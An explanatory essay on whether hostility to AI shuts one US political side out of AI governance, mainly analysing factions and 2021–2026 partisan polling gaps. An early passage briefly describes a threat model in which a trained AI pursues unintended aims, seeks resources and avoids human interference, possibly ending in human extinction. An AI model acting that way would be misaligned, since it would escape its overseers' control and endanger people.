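# Political polarisation over AI and the risk that hostility shuts one side out of AI governance

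## What polarisation, hostility and exclusion mean in the politics of AI

The exclusion claim is the argument that a political side loses influence over how governments and companies control artificial intelligence (AI) when it is hostile to the technology. The claim is best known as a criticism of the American left, which Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, accused of leaving the debate to the right. By the same argument, conservatives who distrust AI companies could also lose influence.

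The claim matters now because officials have begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 on the first meeting of a federal body called the Super Intelligence Force. The body commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. Somebody will have to decide what counts as an incident and which companies must report one, and a party with nobody able to argue those points leaves the decisions to others.

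### AI governance and long-term risk

AI governance covers the laws, executive orders, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Its subjects range from children's access to chatbots to the tests a company must run before releasing a frontier model. In the United States, much of the dispute is over pre-emption, which means a federal law or order overriding state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order made clear where the country's political factions stood on AI, although few leaders had yet taken a strong position.

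Long-term AI risk is the risk of very large or lasting harm from advanced AI, for example through loss of human control. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the result what it will aim at in new situations. People who worry about this think a system more capable than its makers could pursue aims nobody intended, and they point out that almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and less human interference. Some of them think the methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder to "align" AI with human interests, as Kaste (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose position Oldenburg and Papyshev examined in *The Stories We Govern By*, holds the bleakest version of this view.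 It expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

Extreme concentration of power is another form, and it does not require a rogue AI. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to watch, police and fight for them, and those people can refuse. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in August 2026, lists round-the-clock national surveillance and robot soldiers among the powers that AI might give a state.

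The phrase "long-term" can mislead. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) objected that problems of control might do serious harm within a decade, and that the phrase flatters the people who use it by implying they are farsighted. The phrase makes most sense as a description of how long the damage would last, not of when it would begin.

### Gaps, cues and ownership

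Issue polarisation happens when two groups move towards opposite positions on a question. It differs from mutual dislike, because two neighbours can dislike each other's party and still both want the government to inspect AI laboratories. A single poll cannot show polarisation, which is a change over time, but it can show a partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer.

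The size of the gap between two parties doesn't show whether their majorities disagree. Suppose pollsters ask whether companies should have to test frontier models before release, and 90 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans say yes. Most people in both parties want the tests, despite a gap of 30 points. Suppose that on another question 53 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans say yes. The gap is only six points, but the majorities disagree. If the figures on testing had been 85 and 80 a year earlier, the gap would have grown from five points to 30. That growth would be issue polarisation, even though most people in both parties still supported testing.

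Some poll questions show no gap between the two parties' voters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cited a September 2026 poll in which 17 per cent of Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, the same share as among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024.

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about what its supporters should think. Trump sent one that same month, when he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. A Republican with no settled view of AI could learn from the post which opinion goes with the party. The existence of a cue does not show whether many voters follow it.

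Issue ownership is the public's habit of linking an issue with one party, or of trusting that party more to handle it. In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) used survey evidence from Belgium and found that the mental link between a party and an issue differed from a judgement of the party's competence, and that the link had its own effect on how people voted. A voter might think of Democrats whenever AI regulation comes up, because Democrats talk about it most, and still trust Republicans to handle it better.

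### Disliking AI, doubting it and staying away from it

A person can hate AI, think it is a fraud, or refuse to have anything to do with it without doing the other two. Some people do all three, and much of the exclusion claim's plausibility comes from picturing them.

Hostility to AI is dislike of the technology, its makers or its uses. It implies no particular view of what AI can do. MIRI wants governments to halt or severely restrict AI development because it expects the technology to surpass human intelligence. The American Conservative similarly found that religious and populist Republicans fear AI's effects on workers and families because they take its power seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Kagan-Kans names as an exception on the left, warns about AI's dangers without dismissing the technology.

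Capability dismissal is the belief that AI systems cannot do, and will not come to do, what their makers say. It can sit quite happily with affection. Imagine an office manager who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters, likes it, and is sure it will never do anything more than draft letters. She is neither hostile nor absent, but she will see little point in rules for frontier AI. (A theory of how a model works is a different thing again. Someone can hold that language models only predict the next word and still accept that they write working software.)

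Abstention means declining to use AI or to take part in technical and policy work on it. Lack of interest alone can cause it. The American Conservative suggests that the median Republican lawmaker does not oppose the technology but is probably apathetic or ignorant about AI policy.

People who refuse to use AI can still work on AI policy, and the exclusion claim is true only if they stay out of that work too. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, defends a right to refuse harmful systems on principle, even where engineers could build them and whether or not they would be useful. Oldenburg and Papyshev place DAIR among critical scholars of AI, whose school of thought they say informed the European Union's AI Act. If they are right, people who deeply distrust the industry have already helped to shape one of the world's most important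 AI laws.

### The American factions

The exclusion claim refers to political "sides", which are hard to identify in the politics of AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two camps. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) identifies three groups: "doomsayers" who fear extinction, "reformers" concerned with present injustice, and "warriors" who talk about national security and competition with China. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated just after the November 2026 elections, identifies six.

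Three of the six spent heavily on those elections. The tech right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' rules. Its funders include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The AI safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the companies developing it. Its largest backer, Anthropic, is one of those companies. AI populists object mainly to who controls the technology. Their money comes from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

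The remaining factions put no comparable money into campaigns. AI ethics is the camp most concerned with bias and discrimination. MAGA populists, from the nationalist wing of Trump's movement, worry about child safety and the power of large technology firms, and many of them have turned against data centres. Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations adopt new technology, so her map reflects a progressive viewpoint. The American Conservative describes a similar divide within the right. Its "skeptics" include Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah, and its "techno-optimists" include Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The great majority of elected Republicans fall between the two groups and are generally pro-business and open to persuasion.

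Few of these groups fit inside a party. The tech right and the AI safety faction each run separate campaign committees for Democrats and for Republicans. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *AI Factions* (Gage) describes how the campaign before the vote put the progressive senators Elizabeth Warren and Sanders on the same side as Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Trade unions disagree among themselves because building workers want the jobs that data centres bring. *At Netroots Nation Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes a debate on the left in which some organisers called for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others held that the technology was imperial and could not be reformed.

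The AI safety faction wants both parties to take up the issue, while the AI populists want voters to see Democrats as the party that stands up to the industry. If the populists succeed, Democrats will strongly support AI regulation, but Republican politicians will have a new reason to oppose it.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Two of the factions, AI safety and AI ethics, grew out of research communities, and their disagreement bears directly on long-term risk. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, AI safety treats the problem as one of control, while AI ethics treats it as one of justice. Safety research began with philosophical arguments about superintelligence and turned them into engineering problems, such as how people can supervise a system that outperforms them. Ethics research draws on the social sciences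 and critical theory. When an algorithm fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for an old inequality that the system has absorbed and spread.

Ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the catastrophes without good arguments, and some engineers add that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to a factual disagreement about whether people will be able to build AI agents they cannot control. Safety researchers generally think this will eventually happen if progress continues, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible in the foreseeable future. Yet both groups distrust the companies' promises and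 support many of the same regulations.

The two communities seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 per cent of co-authorship links stayed within one community. However, they sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the subjects overlap more than the teams do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4 per cent of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because a paper could be classed as disengaged simply for never mentioning the other field, as most papers in any specialism would be. They classed only 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other side.

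A political party that took advice only from AI ethics researchers would tend to adopt their low estimate of the danger from uncontrollable AI, even if the party were not hostile to technology.

### The claim as a chain

Taken apart, the exclusion claim has four links:

1. Supporters of the two parties come to hold different views of AI.
2. Leaders take up the difference, and AI becomes a party issue.
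3. The hostile side withdraws from technical and policy work, or the people in power refuse it access.
4. Officials and companies write the rules without that side.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than any single link in it. If each of four links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but the example illustrates why evidence for one link, such as a widening partisan gap, gives only limited support to the overall claim.

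The third link covers two mechanisms, withdrawal and exclusion, which have different remedies. A side that has withdrawn can return by studying the subject, but study may not help a side that those in power have shut out. In September 2026 Gage judged that the safety, ethics and AI populist camps all lacked power in Trump's White House. Expertise had not gained the safety camp influence, although its members take AI's capabilities very seriously and have built a research field around them. Belonging to the governing party does not guarantee influence either. The American Conservative reports that techno-optimists dominate the administration's AI policy, leaving Republican skeptics trying to win the administration over.

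These cases show why the claim is hard to test. Parties out of office lose access whatever they think of AI, so a party's absence from AI governance is weak evidence that its hostility caused the exclusion. It is more useful to compare a hostile side with a friendlier one that holds the same offices. Differences in funding can also explain an exclusion that the claim attributes to hostility. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, a left-wing campaigner, accepts that her side may lose the political battle over AI, but she blames thin funding and a failure to take its case to the public.

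The last link depends on whether influence means blocking power or drafting influence. Blocking power is the ability to stop or delay something, such as a data centre or a bill, as in the 99 to 1 Senate vote. Drafting influence is the ability to shape the detailed content of rules, such as what a safety test has to measure. A movement can have plenty of blocking power and very little drafting influence, since hostility may be enough to fill a planning meeting and defeat a data centre without giving the movement a say in how safety tests are written.

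## How far Americans' views of AI divide by party

In 2021 Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. By the autumn of 2026 Democrats worried more, by over 20 percentage points on some questions. On other questions, such as whether the government should make human control of AI a priority, supporters of the two parties still gave much the same answers. The first step in the exclusion claim, that the parties' supporters come to hold different views of AI, is therefore true only of some views.

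### Concern about AI

The longest series of comparable polls comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) put the question to 3,488 adults in June 2026, varying the order of the first two answers so that neither benefited from always being listed first.

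Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap had gone by June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Their figures come from a Pew survey of 5,023 adults and include independents who lean towards a party among its supporters.

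The partisan gap closed between 2023 and 2025 because Democrats became more concerned about AI and Republicans less. Democratic concern rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025. Republican concern fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, which puts it at about 59 per cent in 2023. The national total does not show these opposite shifts. Among all adults, concern jumped from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly moved since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

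In 2026 Democrats overtook Republicans in concern about AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults in February and March what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, 47 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans expected a negative one (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two polls in September found wider gaps. In a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A few days later the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults and found that 76 per cent of Democrats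 and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

These figures don't show that the gap grew from one point to 24 in fifteen months, because the pollsters asked about different things. A person can have many worries about AI without minding how fast it is developing. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a Republican in Albuquerque who feared that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but who said its speed didn't really bother her. Two parties can also differ much more in how many people choose a strong answer like "very serious" than in how many see some risk.

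The evidence that Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans is stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing. Three pollsters asked different questions in 2026, and all found Democrats more worried, by 12 to 24 points. Pew repeated its question in June 2026, but its analysis divided the answers by age and not by party, so it doesn't show how fast the new gap is growing.

Among Americans as a whole, views on the pace of AI barely changed during 2026. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September 64 per cent told AP-NORC much the same thing, despite a month of alarming news about the technology. (The share who thought the pace about right was higher in September, at 27 per cent against 19, but Pew had recorded 16 per cent as "not sure" and AP-NORC's three main answers left almost nobody over.)

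How much more Democrats worry about AI than Republicans also varies by topic. In the Annenberg survey, 47 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of Republicans expected AI to harm the economy, a gap of 20 points. The gap was ten points on relations with China. Majorities of both parties expected AI to help medical research, 56 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans.

The parties are closer still on the worst outcomes. In April 2025, 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans told pollsters at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that AI would threaten the future of humanity. The poll that found Trump and Harris voters equally likely to think AI almost certain to destroy humanity dates from September 2026, the same month as the 24-point gap on "very serious" risks. The two results are compatible because most voters in both camps did not hold that extreme view,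 and those who see a serious but survivable danger could still divide by party.

### How large a gap must be to mean something

Pollsters usually publish one margin of error for the whole sample. The margin for a gap between the parties is larger, because each party's supporters are only part of the sample and the gap combines the errors of two groups.

Suppose that in a poll of 600 Democrats and 500 Republicans, 52 per cent of the Democrats and 47 per cent of the Republicans say that AI worries them. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That comes to 4.0 points for the Democrats and 4.4 for the Republicans. Because the two groups are separate samples, the margin on the five-point gap between them is √(4.0² + 4.4²), or 5.9 points. The true gap could be 11 points, or Republicans could be slightly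 more worried than Democrats.

Real polls are less precise than this. Pollsters give some people's answers more weight than others' so that the sample matches the population in age, education and so on. This weighting adds noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a "design effect" of 1.68, meaning the variance was 68 per cent higher than in a simple random sample of the same size. That design effect would increase the margin of error on the gap in the example by a factor of √1.68, to 7.7 points.

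A change in a gap is even less certain, because it depends on four noisy figures instead of two. If the pollster repeated the survey a year later with groups of the same size, the gap would have to move by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The main party gaps in 2026 polls are larger than their margins of error. Annenberg interviewed 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, so its 12-point gap on AI's overall effect has a margin of error of about seven points. Pew's one-point difference in June 2025 is effectively a tie. These margins cover only random sampling error, not errors from question wording or from who agrees to answer.

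Some month-to-month swings deserve more suspicion. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from a progressive polling project, reports that the share of Republicans with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable view rose 16 points, from −1 in September 2026 to +15 in October. Net scores exaggerate movement, since each person who changes sides counts twice. The favourable share rose only from 47 to 54 per cent. It had been 55 per cent in December 2025, so the September figure may have been unusually low.

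### Trust in AI companies and in the government

Pew has better evidence of change on trust, because it asked the same questions in 2024 and February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The Republican share was 16 points higher than the Democratic share in 2024 and 13 points lower in 2026, a change far too big to be sampling error.

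The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. People who distrust a president tend to distrust the government he runs, whatever they think of AI. A Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, also reported by Anderson and Bishop, supports this explanation. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats' greater trust in the European Union suggests that they had not lost faith in regulation.

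The change in views of companies is harder to explain this way, because no election had replaced the people running them. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figures were 53 and 65 per cent. Either the companies' conduct had changed in ways that pleased Republicans and annoyed Democrats, or both groups had begun to see the companies as Trump's allies.

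The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible brands, found a similar split in May 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. These are score points, not percentages of people, so the match with Pew's 12-point gap is a coincidence. The partisan gap in reputation scores also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had leaned left in the rankings for a decade and that the AI firms had moved right, with one exception.

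Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point between the parties. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The quarrel did not win over Democrats or put off Republicans, perhaps because few people were following it. Navigator Research found in October that 83 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, but 65 per cent were also unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman, so obscurity can't fully explain the difference. Anthropic's score shows that a prominent AI company doesn't have to divide the parties.

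Americans' opinions of Elon Musk, the owner of X, divide sharply by party. His net favourability in the same survey was −20 among all Americans and +31 among Republicans. The gap probably has more to do with his part in Trump's election campaign than with his AI company's products.

In the Harris survey, 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

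### Support for regulation

Most supporters of both parties want the government to regulate AI. In the April 2025 poll at Amherst, described in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans favoured strict regulation. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, the political scientists who ran the poll, had expected a partisan divide because the parties usually disagree about regulating business. When they compared people of similar race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, they found that party had no significant effect on opinion.

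The parties still differed by 12 points, but other differences between Democrats and Republicans, including ideology, could account for the gap. Liberals mostly vote Democratic and conservatives mostly vote Republican, so holding ideology constant removes much of what people ordinarily mean by a party divide. The finding still suggests that in early 2025, among people with a similar general outlook, being a Democrat or a Republican made little difference to opinions on regulation. If the parties had been sending strong cues about AI and their supporters had been following them, we would expect party to matter even among people with the same ideology.

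By the end of that year the raw gap between the parties on regulation still looked small. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported on a Navigator survey of 1,000 registered voters in early December. In it, 63 per cent of Democrats, 59 per cent of Republicans and 52 per cent of independents wanted more regulation to limit AI's possible harm to society.

Only about three months later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a gap of 24 points, with 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. The wording of the questions is a likelier explanation for the difference between the polls than a loss of Republican interest in regulation over the winter. Navigator asked what should happen, while Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had already done, and by then that government was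 Trump's. Another 39 per cent of Republicans said it had done about the right amount. Only 7 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats said it had done too much.

The gap between the parties can be much wider when a question names a politician. The same Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, had she been president instead of Trump, would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI. Seventy-three per cent of Democrats said better, as did 8 per cent of Republicans. That gap of 65 points compares with 24 points on whether the government had done too little. Voters who have barely thought about AI policy can answer the Harris question based on how they feel about her.

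In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters statements about AI from well-known people without naming the speakers. Both researchers are at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against pre-emption. Forty-four per cent of voters agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man, while 32 per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's that developing it is a moral obligation. Both men are prominent on the right, so party loyalty would have been little guide to voters even if they had known the names.

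The same survey covered almost 6,200 people, many of them in six states, five of which vote Republican. About 80 per cent nationwide wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62 per cent thought states should be free to regulate AI's use in businesses and homes. Support was strong among both Trump's and Harris's voters. In an experiment, Toscano and Stone also asked each respondent about a candidate whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Both sides' voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured liability for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral on pre-emption, although those in several of the six states disliked it. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair.

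Surveys closer to the 2026 elections also found broad support for regulating AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64 per cent of likely voters wanted government regulation of AI in September, up from 61 per cent in March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Majorities that large must include some Republicans, given their share of the electorate.

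The agreement is strongest on general aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reported similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans also held similar views on protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats cared more about environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

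Survey respondents can call several aims important without choosing between them. Someone who wants both human control and victory over China need not say what should happen when a safety test delays an American model, but lawmakers have to decide. The polls therefore show that Republican politicians could support frontier AI rules without defying their voters, but not that those voters would stay supportive once party leaders began arguing over the trade-offs.

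### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls have produced contradictory results on which party Americans trust more to handle AI. An NBC News poll reported in March 2026 had the parties one point apart (The Washington Times, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a two-point Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September. Within a week Rasmussen Reports, whose results have often favoured Republicans, reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. By the end of the month the Quinnipiac University Poll had Democrats 13 points ahead, but AP-NORC found almost no difference.

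| Poll | Date in 2026 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Named neither party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, in The Washington Times | 27 February to 3 March | 19 | 20 | 61 |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | 15 September (release) | 40 | 42 | 18 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24 to 28 September | 23 | 21 | 56 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 29 September (release) | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| Navigator Research | 1 to 5 October | 32 | 23 | 45 |

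Much of the variation comes from the last column, which is the remainder after the two parties' shares. AP-NORC let respondents say they trusted both parties equally or neither, and more than half did. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Undecided people who feel pressed to choose will often name the party they usually support, which raises both parties' figures but reveals little about their views on AI.

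Republicans led on AI by two points in one September poll and trailed by 13 in another. The answer options can't explain the gap, since most people named a party in both polls. Nor did one pollster reach a more Democratic group of voters, since Democrats' lead on the economy, a more familiar issue, was seven points in the New York Times/Siena poll and six in Quinnipiac's. If each pollster reached about 1,000 people, chance could plausibly produce a difference of about ten points between the two leads, after allowing for weighting, but is unlikely to produce one of 15. The remaining explanations are the exact wording of the questions and the timing. Trump was attacking AI "doomers" in mid-September while industry insiders were warning of catastrophe, and some voters may have changed their minds over the following fortnight.

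Trump's name could also have affected the October result. Navigator Research compared trust in Democrats with trust in "Trump and Republicans", and 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues reported trust in "Republicans", and the parties were about level, at 25 per cent for Republicans and 23 for Democrats. Between the two surveys the Republican share fell two points and the Democratic share rose nine, so most of the Democrats' gain came from people who had named neither party.

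Democrats probably gained a modest advantage on AI during 2026, but neither party was clearly the more trusted on the issue before the November elections. In Navigator's October survey, more than two in five Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 per cent on immigration and 26 per cent on jobs and the economy. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half of each group told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that roughly three in ten on each side trusted neither.

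### Age, sex and education

Party is one of several divides in Americans' views of AI, and on some questions it isn't the largest. According to Rothschild, Republicans in the New York Times/Siena poll led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by six among women.

Young Americans have changed their minds about AI more than older Americans have. In 2021, 31 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 43 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center found that by June 2026 the figures were 55 and 59 per cent, so the gap had narrowed from 12 points to four. Young adults are now more pessimistic than older ones about AI's effect on society. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected that effect to be negative over the next 20 years, compared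 with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

Results for young men depend on the pollster. In December 2025 Navigator (Russell and colleagues) found that 63 per cent of men under 55 had a favourable view of AI, compared with 49 per cent of all respondents. About three months later, NBC News found that men aged 18 to 34 had a net rating of −44, nearly the same as women of that age (−41), while men over 50 were at +2. Opinion can't have fallen that far in three months. Navigator's group includes men up to 54, while NBC's stops at 34, and the pollsters recruited people in different ways. NBC's respondents were also much less favourable overall, at 26 per cent.

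Russell and colleagues judged that sex and age divided Americans on AI more than anything else. In their survey, 57 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women viewed AI favourably. Republicans gave AI a net rating of +17 and Democrats gave it +2, which Russell and colleagues called a small difference by the standards of other national issues. Less than a year later, the partisan gaps on the pace and risk of AI exceeded 20 points.

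Graduates, white-collar workers and households with incomes over $100,000 liked AI more than other people did. Toscano and Stone also found that graduates were much less worried about losing their jobs to AI within two years. Although graduates have leaned Democratic in recent elections, Democrats worry more about their jobs than Republicans do. In the Annenberg survey, among people who work, about half of Democrats feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, against just under a third of Republicans.

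Young voters lean Democratic, so some of the apparent party gap is a difference between generations. Simple percentages can't separate the effects of age and party. The analysis by Eichen and colleagues could, but it dates from April 2025, before Democrats became the more worried party.

Worry has not kept many Democrats from using AI. In the Annenberg survey, 22 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used or interacted with AI almost every day, while 18 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans had not used it in the past month. Among Americans who dislike AI, 35 per cent told Navigator Research that they use it anyway.

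## Whether the same divide appears in other countries

Surveys outside the United States have found only small and inconsistent differences between left and right over AI, though there is reason to expect larger ones. In *BSA 42* (2025), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues describe AI as not politically neutral because it raises concerns about power, equity and governance, which left and right have argued over for generations. If those disagreements produced the American divide, similar divides should appear in most democracies. If the American divide comes instead from a two-party system and a president who has embraced the industry, other countries could split along different lines or hardly at all.

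### A survey of seven countries

The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. They placed people on the left or right by averaging their answers to three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities.

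Ideology made almost no difference. People on the left scored 0.09 points higher than people in the centre, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, but both differences could be due to chance. By comparison, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, while the other two features each changed that likelihood by only about three points. The researchers had predicted that the left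 would prefer government rules more strongly than the right, but the difference was modest.

Social position mattered more. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. Safety's advantage over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the first group. Ministers and their advisers are most likely to come from that group.

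These results could still miss a divide in one country, because the estimates for ideology pool all seven. Americans made up about a seventh of the sample. If left and right differed by 0.9 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the pooled difference would be about 0.13, which is what Lundgren and Tallberg found. Their estimate also compares people with similar views of AI's risks. If the left supports regulation because it sees more danger, the estimate will attribute little of that support to ideology. The conjoint comparison doesn't have this second problem, so it is better evidence that left and right want similar rules.

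### Germany, Italy and Toronto

An earlier German survey did find a gap between left and right. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, before the European Union had adopted its AI Act. They built a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each survey answer depends on other answers, and used it to estimate support for legal requirements on AI by voting intention. Estimated support was 94.4 per cent among people intending to vote for the left, 87.6 per cent among those intending to vote for the right, and 83.9 per cent among everyone else, including non-voters.

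Voting intention barely predicted whether Germans saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, or whether they feared it would become uncontrollable. In the United States, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans differed widely over the danger by September 2026. Germans did differ slightly by party over what to do about AI, with left-wing voters keener on restricting it. Left-wing voters were also more likely to have heard of the planned European law, by 29 per cent to 19. This suggests they were paying more attention to the rules, although having heard of a law is only weak evidence of that.

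In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how voters respond when politicians talk about AI. Their preregistered survey covered 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and early November 2024. Some people read no statement, while the others read one by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of automation and AI.

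Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition about AI, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about three points. The statements had the most effect on people who had started with the opposite view, which brought opinions closer together. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in these effects by ideology or by country. Two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

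People on the left and right could react similarly to a statement even if their opinions differed beforehand, so the experiment can't rule out an existing left-right gap in opinion. Americans may be divided because they know Trump supports AI, and the experiment couldn't reproduce that effect because its politician was fictitious and had no party.

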